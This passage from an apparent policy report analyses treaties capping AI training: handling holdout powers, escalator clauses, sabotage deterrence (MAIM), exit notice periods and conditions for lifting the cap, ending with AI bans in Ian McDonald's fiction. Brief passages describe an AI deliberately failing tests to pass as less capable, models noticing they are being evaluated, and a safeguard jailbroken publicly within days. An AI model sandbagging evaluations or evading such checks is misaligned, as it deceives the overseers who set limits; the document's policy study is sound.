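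Scher and colleagues considered making breakout much slower by scrapping the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this to preserve useful AI, and they rely on inspections instead. Members cannot inspect or scrap an outsider's chips, but they can watch it build large data centres, because construction is usually visible by satellite and takes much longer than most of these training runs. Counting a major power's data centres would therefore give better warning than trying to catch a training run in progress.

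### What a lead buys

If members stop and the outsider carries on, the time it takes to catch up should roughly equal its current lag. In 2025, Scher and colleagues put China about six months behind the United States, as did Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Newer estimates compare open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) covers hacking skills. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the gap on general benchmarks at only about three months in early December.

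Neither figure directly measures the gap between the two countries, because the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models and Chinese companies may too. Still, three to seven months is a reasonable range for how long the members would stay ahead of the outsider if they halted alone.

Members could stretch that time by slowing down without stopping, which keeps them ahead for longer, or by denying the outsider chips. Suppose the lead is *L* months, the outsider moves at a speed *o* and the members at a slower speed *m*, both as fractions of the outsider's normal speed. The outsider then draws level after

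*L* ÷ (*o* − *m*) months.

| Members | Outsider | With a 3-month lead | With a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Normal speed | 3 months | 7 months |
| Half speed | Normal speed | 6 months | 14 months |
| Stop | Half speed | 6 months | 14 months |
| Quarter speed | Half speed | 12 months | 28 months |

The bottom row comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research. But that figure depends on export controls halving the outsider's speed, which nobody has shown they can do, and on both sides keeping a steady pace. The outsider might slow down once it had no newer foreign models to imitate, or speed up if its own models began to do much of the research. However long the lead lasts, members need to decide in advance what they will do when it runs out.

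### Waiting for the missing power

The members could delay any cap by writing the treaty to take effect only when both the United States and China have ratified it. No state would then give up a lead unless the other power also accepted the cap, and a state that refused would gain nothing, because its rivals would continue at full speed. That state might also change its mind later. *Against racing to AGI* argues that it is implausible to treat a rival as certain to race, and that a state can influence the rival's choice.

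If governments wait, a cap may no longer work by the time they adopt it. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments could wait until one already existed, and a cap on training would then come too late. Chips also spread in the meantime. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them as they understood what was at stake.

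Waiting also lets the most reluctant government veto protections for everyone else. Members can reduce this harm by postponing only the cap while they register their chips, test inspections on each other and agree on the text. These steps don't reduce members' lead, and they would shorten the delay if the holdout changed its mind after a serious accident.

### Keeping a lead in reserve

Members could instead accept limits now but keep enough in reserve to overtake the outsider again if necessary. That reserve might be powerful models that they keep locked away, or more chips than the outsider has. A coalition with ten times as many chips could match the outsider's 116-day training run in under 12 days.

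Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* comes closest to a plan for dealing with a major power that refuses to join, though it contains no cap on training. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking machines freely and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and share the economic benefits of AI, so that staying outside became steadily less attractive. Within each country, independent testers would examine large models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of any model that failed. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join. If it doesn't, the coalition would at least be in the best position to contain and outcompete the regimes that stay out.

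A major advantage of this approach is that it can start without China. It also makes restraint practical, because a member can use part of its lead to work on safety without falling behind. How much it can use depends on the size of the lead, which is currently seven months. Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, but the current lead is less than a fifth as long.

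The reserve is also hard to keep. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model from an American company if it wanted to. Idle chips are safer from theft, but members would have to know when to switch them on, and their companies would press them to do so early.

The outsider may also see a reserve as preparation for conquest. If it believes that members will use their lead to dominate it, it has a reason to attack while it still can. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies how the United States could lower the risk of such a preventive war by convincing rivals that it would not use advanced AI to dominate them. It suggests that partial reassurance may be enough to keep rivals from going to war.

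In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives an example of a possible reassurance. The United States could write into the rules that govern its models that they must not help to overthrow foreign governments, and must block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. The United States might well refuse such a strict constraint. Delaney also doubts that any promise made beforehand could bind a state that had become too strong for others to punish.

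Two studies from the research institute RAND propose ways to reduce the reward for coming first in the AI race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that steadied the Cold War's nuclear rivalry and proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to race or to strike first, and it can build much of that resilience without anyone else's consent. But resilience protects it mainly from a rival that controls its AI, and much less from a superintelligence that nobody controls. That danger is the main reason for having a cap.

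### Letting members exceed the cap

A treaty can also allow members to go past the limit if an outsider does. The naval powers tried this in the 1930s. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 kept most of this system in force until the end of 1936. When the powers met in London again in December 1935, Japan demanded equality. The others refused, and Japan walked out on 15 January 1936.

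Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty without Japan on 25 March. Italy also stayed out, largely because of the quarrel over its invasion of Ethiopia. The treaty kept the limit of 35,000 tons and lowered the gun limit to 14 inches, but it included two provisions that became known as escalator clauses. If Japan or Italy had not accepted the smaller guns by 1 April 1937, the gun limit would return to 16 inches. Under Article 25, members could exceed the treaty's limits if another country built ships above them and national security required a response.

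Japan did not accept, so the gun limit rose. In November 1937 Japan secretly began building the battleship *Yamato*. Early in 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building ships larger than the treaty allowed, and it declined to say. They invoked Article 25 and in June raised the tonnage limit to 45,000 tons.

| | Size (tons) | Guns (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Washington limit, 1922 | 35,000 | 16 |
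| London limit, March 1936 | 35,000 | 14 |
| London limit after April 1937 | 35,000 | 16 |
| London limit after June 1938 | 45,000 | 16 |
| *Yamato*, outside the treaty | more than 60,000 | 18.1 |

The new limit was still far below what Japan was building. The members had abandoned the old limit because Japan stayed silent about its plans, but without knowing those plans they could not tell how high the new limit needed to be.

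The clauses were most useful to members that had prepared for them. American designers had planned the North Carolina class so that it could take 16-inch guns with only minor changes, although its armour could not withstand 16-inch shells. Britain needed ships urgently and kept its 14-inch guns because a redesign would have delayed them by 18 months. It later planned six larger battleships, the Lion class, but finished none. The outbreak of war in September 1939 effectively ended the treaty before it was clear whether the higher limit would hold.

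An escalator clause in an AI agreement would let members train models as large as the outsider's. This would ease the fear of being trapped by the limit, which might persuade cautious governments to sign, and it would make staying outside less rewarding. In the illustrative game, at a 1% chance of catastrophe, the clause cuts an outsider's expected payoff from racing from 8.9 to −1, below the 5 it would get by joining. The clause loses this effect if joining means permanent second place, which has a payoff of −5 in the game. Japan made roughly this complaint about the naval treaties.

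The main problem with letting members match an outsider is that the outsider ends up setting the limit. If members had capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP and China trained a model with 10²⁶, the members' cap would rise to 10²⁶ too, however dangerous models of that size might be. A naval treaty could survive this fairly well, because a bigger battleship threatens only the enemy, but if the builders of an AI system may lose control of it, a second such system makes everyone less safe.

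Britain's experience suggests that members should keep designs for larger models ready, but the draft by Scher and colleagues forbids much of the research this would require. If the outsider improved its methods in the meantime, members would still be behind after matching its computing power.

A narrower clause would avoid some of this. It could require good evidence of what the outsider had trained, raise the cap only to that level, and lapse after a few months unless the members renewed it. The inspections would continue throughout. If the outsider joined, members could then return to a lower limit for new training, though the models they had trained in the meantime would still exist.

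### Threatening to sabotage the outsider

The remaining response is to disrupt the outsider's projects, or to threaten to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

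In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly develop weapons that nobody could resist, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not trust it to use that power peacefully, and they would suffer too if it lost control of its AI. They are also able to intervene, because frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

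Rivals would begin with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The project's owner would have a chance to back down at every step. To keep the conflict from escalating uncontrollably, Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to discuss which projects they would treat as threats, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see what they are doing.

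Is this a forecast or a recommendation? It is both, and Delaney separates the two. The forecast rests on three premises, which Delaney states for a case in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70% likely).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
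- If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a plausible chain of reasoning can lead to an unlikely result.

Delaney also argues that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, but would have a better reason to negotiate if China offered to slow down too. Members of a treaty would already be under a cap when they threatened an outsider, so they could offer it the same limit and inspections. Two states that were both racing could not credibly make that offer.

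### Detection, escalation and red lines

A state can sabotage a project only if it knows the project exists. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, describes two opposite mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was close to superintelligence. Or they might miss a new method that needed few chips, much as the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. If each side knows that the other may strike based on poor information, each has a reason to strike first.

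Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but it doesn't show that threatening sabotage reduces them. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threats to give states leverage to demand inspections, which would give them better information. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a state needs to detect a violation before it can threaten to punish one, and it would get the means of detection only after the threat had worked. A treaty could partly solve this problem, since its members would already have inspections to offer in exchange, but they would still depend on spying until the outsider agreed.

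Sabotage might also achieve little. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack destroyed the same share of 100,000 chips, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 130 days instead of 116. Stretching it to a year would require destroying more than two-thirds of the chips. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. A saboteur could achieve more by corrupting a model during training, but its developers could return to an earlier saved copy once they noticed.

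A determined state might race despite the threat of attack. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts voluntarily or is attacked, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can still steer the state away from the riskiest methods, and that protecting a project against attack takes resources away from research. This answer is sensible, but it concedes that sabotage would only slow an outsider down, and members who had stopped completely would need much more than that.

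Escalation is an even more serious danger. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can deter sabotage as it deters other attacks. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders considering an attack on China would face a similar choice. Delaney's list of possible attacks ranges from cyberattacks through the assassination of researchers and missile strikes to high-altitude nuclear explosions, which could set American AI back by years. A sane government would be least willing to order the most effective of these attacks.

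Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing total dominance is itself an act of aggression and that sabotaging that effort would be self-defence. They expect other countries to accept this view as they come to understand superintelligence. But a government under attack usually decides for itself who started the conflict, and this one would have nuclear weapons.

Rivals also need to know what would provoke an attack. In nuclear deterrence, a missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a state could take many small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They expect recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. MIRI thinks recursion might go too fast for that, and that this line leaves almost no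 margin for error. AI is also approaching the line gradually. It already does a growing share of the research at leading companies, and an outside observer could hardly tell when it began to do all of it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line need not be precise. Nobody has taken down the American power grid, even though it is unclear exactly which cyberattack would bring American nuclear retaliation. But this example also supports the other side, because uncertainty about retaliation may likewise deter sabotage of American data centres, and of Chinese ones if Beijing makes similar threats.

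MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can see these more easily than they can judge what a model can do, and there would be more time to negotiate before anything dangerous existed. This is a reason for a treaty to limit the size of data centres as well as training. The drawback is that members would be threatening a major power over ordinary buildings that might never produce a dangerous model.

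### Force under the draft agreement

MIRI's researchers do not reject threats in principle. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that the signatories of an AI moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and the draft by Scher and colleagues turns that idea into legal text. Its measures overlap with the escalation ladder in MAIM but add milder steps and exclude the most extreme ones.

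| | MAIM | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before any sabotage | Talks about which projects are unacceptable | Trade and asset restrictions, visa bans, appeal to the UN Security Council |
| Sabotage | Covert at first, then open cyberattacks | Cyber operations, seizure of chip clusters |
| Military force | Strikes on data centres | Strikes on AI hardware and facilities, as a last resort |
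| Beyond AI | Possible at the top of the ladder | No regime change, annexation or wider war aims |
| Publicity | Attackers may stay anonymous | Public statement of the purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping |
| Review | None | The Executive Council reviews each action |

The draft's rules would probably make force less open to abuse. An outsider could read in advance what would trigger an attack and what would end it, and members could not use AI as an excuse to seize territory. But most of these safeguards assume that the states involved have signed. Members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or to retaliate, but an outsider has made no such promise, and a nuclear power would decide for itself how to respond.

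Some of the milder steps would also fail. An appeal to the Security Council, for example, could not produce binding measures against China, Russia or the United States, because each can veto its resolutions. The draft also lets a single member state take Protective Actions on credible evidence, and the Council reviews these actions but does not have to approve them first. A member that felt especially threatened could therefore draw the others into a confrontation with a nuclear power.

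The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite all involve states weaker than China, which would be far harder to coerce. The United States and Israel reportedly used Stuxnet against Iran, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. American-led forces bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The sanctions imposed on North Korea after it tested a nuclear device in 2006 did not stop its programme.

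The draft's low cap makes this problem worse. The draft treats anyone who exceeds its limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, and it allows necessary and proportionate Protective Actions against such attempts. Chinese companies were already training models above 10²⁴ FLOP before the draft appeared. If China refused to join and those companies carried on, members could claim grounds for sabotage from the first day. They would then either carry out their threats over models that nobody considers catastrophic, or ignore the violations and show China that the threats were empty. A separate, much higher threshold for using force would be more credible, while the low cap would still limit members' own training runs.

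## Raising the limit and leaving the agreement

A government that accepts a cap on AI will want the option to leave if the cap proves to be a mistake, but it will not want its rivals to leave easily. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. States cannot foresee how a treaty will turn out, so more of them will join, and accept stricter duties, if they can leave later. But the same clause lets a member leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, which gives the others less reason to invest in complying.

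States rarely leave treaties. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, but they involved only 191 of 5,416 agreements (3.5%).

A long notice period might satisfy both the wish to be able to leave and the wish for time to react when another member does. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) analysed 619 agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, though few agreements have them. States also preferred the kinds of withdrawal clause they had signed before, which is a reason to borrow wording from older treaties. These findings may not apply to AI, because an extra year's notice is a small burden on a state in most environmental agreements but could decide an AI race.

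Drafters could also leave out the exit clause. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty without one, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Humphrey Waldock, who worked on the rule for the UN, thought disarmament treaties should continue indefinitely, so lawyers might well treat an AI cap the same way. Leaving would then be illegal, but a government could still use its chips for a forbidden training run.

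### How earlier treaties end

Finke surveyed the exit rules of several arms control and environmental treaties.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | Who has given notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until at least the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then unlimited | 3 months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
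| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| Ozone convention and Montreal Protocol, 1985 and 1987 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), 1991 | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
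| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 1 year, but not during an armed conflict | Nobody |

None of these treaties includes a condition for ending it once it has succeeded. That is understandable for nuclear weapons, which nobody expects to become safe. But a conditional cap on AI is supposed to last until people can develop more powerful systems safely, so its drafters need a test of success, which they cannot copy from an older treaty.

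### Conditions for raising the cap

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies try to get the cap lifted and others try to keep it.
- Verifiability is whether all members can tell, from evidence they trust, that the condition has been met.
- Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom members keep to change their minds.
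- Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy as the most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The current American administration does not, and would probably put sovereignty first.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
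|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Low or medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

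If the treaty sets no condition for lifting the cap, members can lift it only by unanimous consent, and they might keep it long after the danger has passed. A fixed time limit is easy to check, but the risks may not have fallen by the time it expires. Companies that expect the cap to lapse could also spend the final months preparing for much larger training runs.

A period without incidents would mainly show that existing models are under control, which is weak evidence that stronger ones would be. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose. The medium rating for accuracy therefore seems generous. If the treaty required a particular state to take part in the worldwide project, that state could keep the cap in force by refusing.

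Preparedness, the only condition with high accuracy, covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. Members could ask a council of experts whether lifting the cap would substantially raise the chance of catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years. But governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter or how much risk is acceptable. Members could instead give the council a list of technical problems, such as building a useful AI system with a mathematical proof that it meets certain safety requirements, or fully explaining a capable model's output in concepts that people understand. Each state might also have to publish a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

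Narrow technical conditions for raising the cap can be misleading. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people beat it within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap shortly before the safeguard failed.

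### Five years, then new conditions

Finke doesn't think anyone can specify adequate conditions yet, and recommends a cap that lasts five years while a new organisation works them out. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society, and members would then have to approve them. If members could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

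The idea comes from the ozone treaties. The 1985 convention committed states mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, so Finke would apply the limits from the start and leave only the conditions for raising them until later.

A sceptical government that would refuse an indefinite cap might accept a five-year one. The weak point is deadlock. The agreement apparently ends unless members agree to continue, so a government that wants to resume large training runs could reject every proposed condition. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the conditions, but that group would almost certainly include the United States and China, and either might refuse. It would be safer to make the two-year extension automatic. A dissatisfied member would be bound for only two more years, and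 the others would have time to change its mind.

Ending the cap all at once would also be dangerous. After five years, developers would have better methods and perhaps many more chips, so their first unrestricted models could be far more capable than anything researchers had studied. Raising the cap gradually, as Finke proposes, would avoid this jump, but only once conditions are in place.

### Decades or steps

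In the draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, the cap stays unless the United States and China both agree to change it. The conditions they suggest for doing so, which include years of success in alignment research and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, could take decades to meet. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but say it might not be enough. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can cut short.

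One objection is that a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need good reason to trust the systems doing the work. The draft provides for regular review. Its technical body can test new models trained within the limits, and members hold a conference every three years, but only the Executive Council can amend the agreement.

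A long halt makes it hard to gather evidence for ending it. Researchers could study existing models and new ones below the cap, but a consensus about superintelligence would have to rest on theory or on extrapolation from much weaker systems. Under a stepped limit, members could raise the cap tenfold, study the resulting models for a year or two, and raise it again only if the safeguards had worked. Three such steps would take the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI's proposed limits would loosen in a similar way. A stepped limit would also give members some of the benefits of better AI sooner, so they would have less reason to leave.

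Raising the limit in steps is safe only if dangerous behaviour appears in a mild form before it becomes uncontrollable. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, several successful steps could create false confidence. But Amodei believes early failures are informative, and if he is right, a decades-long halt would deprive researchers of much of the best evidence.

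Algorithmic progress also makes each step up in the cap larger than it looks. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, leaving a cap unchanged for 25 months has about the same effect as raising it tenfold. Members who waited that long and then raised the cap tenfold would in effect have taken two tenfold steps. To avoid this, they would need to slow algorithmic progress or raise the cap by less.

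### A notice period of four months

Finke bases the notice period for leaving the agreement on a scenario in which a country outside it, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. A member should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site would take twelve months.

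The reasoning becomes clearer as a formula. Let *B* be the time the outsider needs to build, *D* the delay before members notice, *T*ₒ the outsider's training time and *T*ₘ that of the member that leaves. If the member gives notice as soon as it sees the construction, the longest notice period that still lets it finish first is

*B* − *D* + *T*ₒ − *T*ₘ.

Finke's figure follows if members notice at once and both training runs take equally long. The next table varies these assumptions, using the draft's assumed H100 speed.

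| Situation | Longest notice period |
|---|---|
| Four months to build, noticed at once, equal training times | 4 months |
| The same, but members notice after two months | 2 months |
| Twelve months to build, noticed at once, equal training times | 12 months |
| Cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, four months to build, outsider has 100,000 chips and the member 1 million | More than 7 months |
| Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, outsider already has 1,000 chips running | Less than 12 days |

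Finke's most important assumption is that members cannot reliably predict or prevent growth in an outsider's computing power. If they could track its chip purchases, they would have warning before construction began and could accept a longer notice period. Finke also assumes a cap high enough that a training run at the cap needs a large data centre. Under the much lower cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues, an outsider might not have to build anything, and no practical notice period would be short enough.

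Members also want a long notice period to protect them from each other. A departing state with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP 12 days after its notice expired. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) cites political scientist Barbara Koremenos's finding that treaties whose members are tempted to cheat tend to have longer notice periods. A four-month notice period would be shorter than about 70% of those in a sample of 86 agreements that Finke cites. An escalator clause could deal with outsiders separately by letting all members exceed the cap together while inspections continued. The notice period for leaving could then be much longer.

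### The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty to limit their defences against long-range nuclear missiles. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001. He said the treaty made it harder for the United States to defend itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states.

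The clause made the departure orderly but did not prevent it. The United States decided for itself whether events were extraordinary, and Russia could not appeal. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) accepted that the treaty gave each side the right to withdraw. He called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, whose missiles could get through missile defences. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a treaty to reduce nuclear warheads.

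Bush's reason resembles Finke's scenario because the danger Bush cited came mainly from states outside the treaty. A member of an AI agreement could make the same argument about almost any outsider with a growing chip industry. The remaining members would probably react less calmly than Putin did, because they could not be confident of withstanding a much more capable AI system.

### North Korea's one-day notice

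In February 1993 the IAEA's board backed a request for an inspection in North Korea. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement on 1 April, and in May the Security Council only invited it to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. According to a United Nations web page, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

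North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003, effective the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of it in 1993, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, and the Security Council imposed sanctions (International Peace Institute, 2010). Several governments, including the US government, still dispute that the withdrawal was valid, but their objection did not bring the inspectors back or stop the weapons programme.

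In 1993, the notice period gave the United States three months to negotiate and helped keep North Korea in the treaty for almost ten more years. In 2003, it gave no useful warning. An AI agreement could close this loophole by requiring a state that suspends its notice to start the full notice period again if it later decides to leave. Inspections should also continue until the last day, since a state may give notice because inspectors are about to find something.

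### Making departure harder

Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which a departing state must give up its chipmaking machines and large chip clusters. After leaving, it could still face sanctions and sabotage if it works towards superintelligence. These terms remove most of a small country's reason to leave. But the United States or China could refuse to hand anything over, and the other members would then have to decide whether to confront a nuclear power.

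Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. Members could also keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement, or build chips that stop working unless several members keep renewing the chips' licences. These measures would still work if a major power refused to cooperate, provided it could not remove or bypass them. But the same chips run ordinary services, so a state would be giving its rivals power over part of its economy. Licences that last several months would probably be the easiest to accept, because a state would have time to settle a dispute with the others before its chips stopped working.

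## AI limits imagined in novels, films and forecasts

Novelists and film-makers imagined bans on advanced AI long before anyone drafted a treaty. To make these bans believable, they had to settle many of the questions that drafters face, such as who measures an AI and what happens when a neighbouring state refuses to join. Their stories can show that a particular failure is possible, but they are not evidence that it is likely, because writers choose events to suit the plot and a successful ban offers less drama.

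The British writer Ian McDonald describes one such regime in unusual detail in the novel *River of Gods* (2004) and several related stories. By 2047, India has split into rival states, including Awadh, with its capital in Delhi, and Bharat, with its capital in Varanasi. AIs, which McDonald calls "aeais", do jobs ranging from accounting to acting in soap operas. The Hamilton Acts, a set of American laws that other countries can adopt, ban the most capable aeais. Police known as Krishna Cops hunt these aeais and "excommunicate", or destroy, them.

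In Ian McDonald's "The Djinn's Wife" (2006), a Delhi dancer marries an aeai, or artificial intelligence, not long before the future state of Awadh adopts the Hamilton Acts, which restrict AI. In his "The Little Goddess" (2005), a young woman smuggles aeais out of Awadh at about the same time.

### Where the law draws the line

McDonald grades aeais by how well they pass for human, but accounts of the legal limit differ. In the usual summary of *River of Gods*, the law bans aeais above Level 2.5, which can pass the Turing test (people who talk to them cannot tell them from a human). FactorDaily, an Indian technology site, puts the novel's limit at Level 3. For "The Djinn's Wife", the science fiction journal Vector (2006) gives 2.8. *The 2007 Hugo Award* (2007), a review of nominated stories, gives no number and describes a ban on AIs at least as complex as humans.

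In *The Little Goddess*, the limit depends on the country. Ashok, who breeds aeais (AIs) in Delhi, hears a rumour that Awadh will ban everything above 2.5, and Bharat later sets its limit at 2.8.

Even an agreed level would be hard to apply. According to Vector, a Level 2.8 aeai is indistinguishable from a human 95% of the time, but Ashok says 99%. An aeai that passes 95% of the time would give itself away about five times in a hundred conversations, and one that passes 99% of the time about once, so the stronger aeai could pass for the weaker one by making about four deliberate mistakes. McDonald anticipated this problem in the novel, where an aeai soap star tells a journalist that any aeai clever enough to pass the Turing test would also know to fail it. About twenty years later, AI companies began to report that their models could tell when somebody was testing them.

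The levels also measure resemblance to humans, which is a poor guide to danger. One of the aeais that Ashok smuggles only casts horoscopes. He calls it "not very smart", yet at Level 2.6 it would be illegal if the rumour about Awadh's limit were true. Others are useful. When the narrator flees with five aeais in her head, the medical one recognises coeliac disease in a baby on a bus, and an engineering one gets the bus moving after its alternator seizes. The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to preserve such uses by leaving specific applications like medical diagnosis unrestricted, an exception that the Hamilton Acts, as McDonald describes them, do not have.

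### Why Awadh signs and Bharat refuses

Grant (2006), in *A journey into India's future*, attributes the ban to a United Nations decree and says the American government fears that advanced AIs will surpass their makers and perhaps destroy humanity. But in McDonald's stories, each Indian state decides for itself whether to adopt the American rules. Ashok has also heard a religious argument for the rules, that aeais mock the human soul, but Awadh's government signs for other reasons.

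Ashok boasts that one district of Delhi has more graduates than California, and he expects the Acts to ruin Awadh's economy, which is built on information technology. He also thinks the Americans won't insist, because they need Awadh's aeais for cryptography, but he turns out to be wrong. McDonald has Awadh's parliament vote on the Acts at ten in the morning. At noon, the prime minister and the American ambassador will announce a trade package that gives Awadh Most Favoured Nation status. They scheduled the announcement before parliament voted, so they presumably know the result.

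*The 2007 Hugo Award* explains that during a long drought in "The Djinn's Wife", Awadh plans to dam the Ganges, which would effectively cut off Bharat's water, and hopes to win American support by outlawing advanced AI. The dam also changes politics inside Awadh. When the narrator of *The Little Goddess* runs away from a husband whose family is building a dam, Ashok tells her that the family has far more influence in parliament than a software entrepreneur does.

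Goldstein and Salib would threaten to restrict China's trade to obtain an AI deal, whereas the Americans in McDonald's stories mainly offer rewards. Rewards are a plausible way to gain members because they can work on a government that does not believe AI is dangerous. But this reward helps Awadh take water from Bharat, the neighbour whose cooperation matters most to the ban, and both stories end with the two states close to war. Washington would have had a better chance with Bharat if the bargain had included a fair division of the river.

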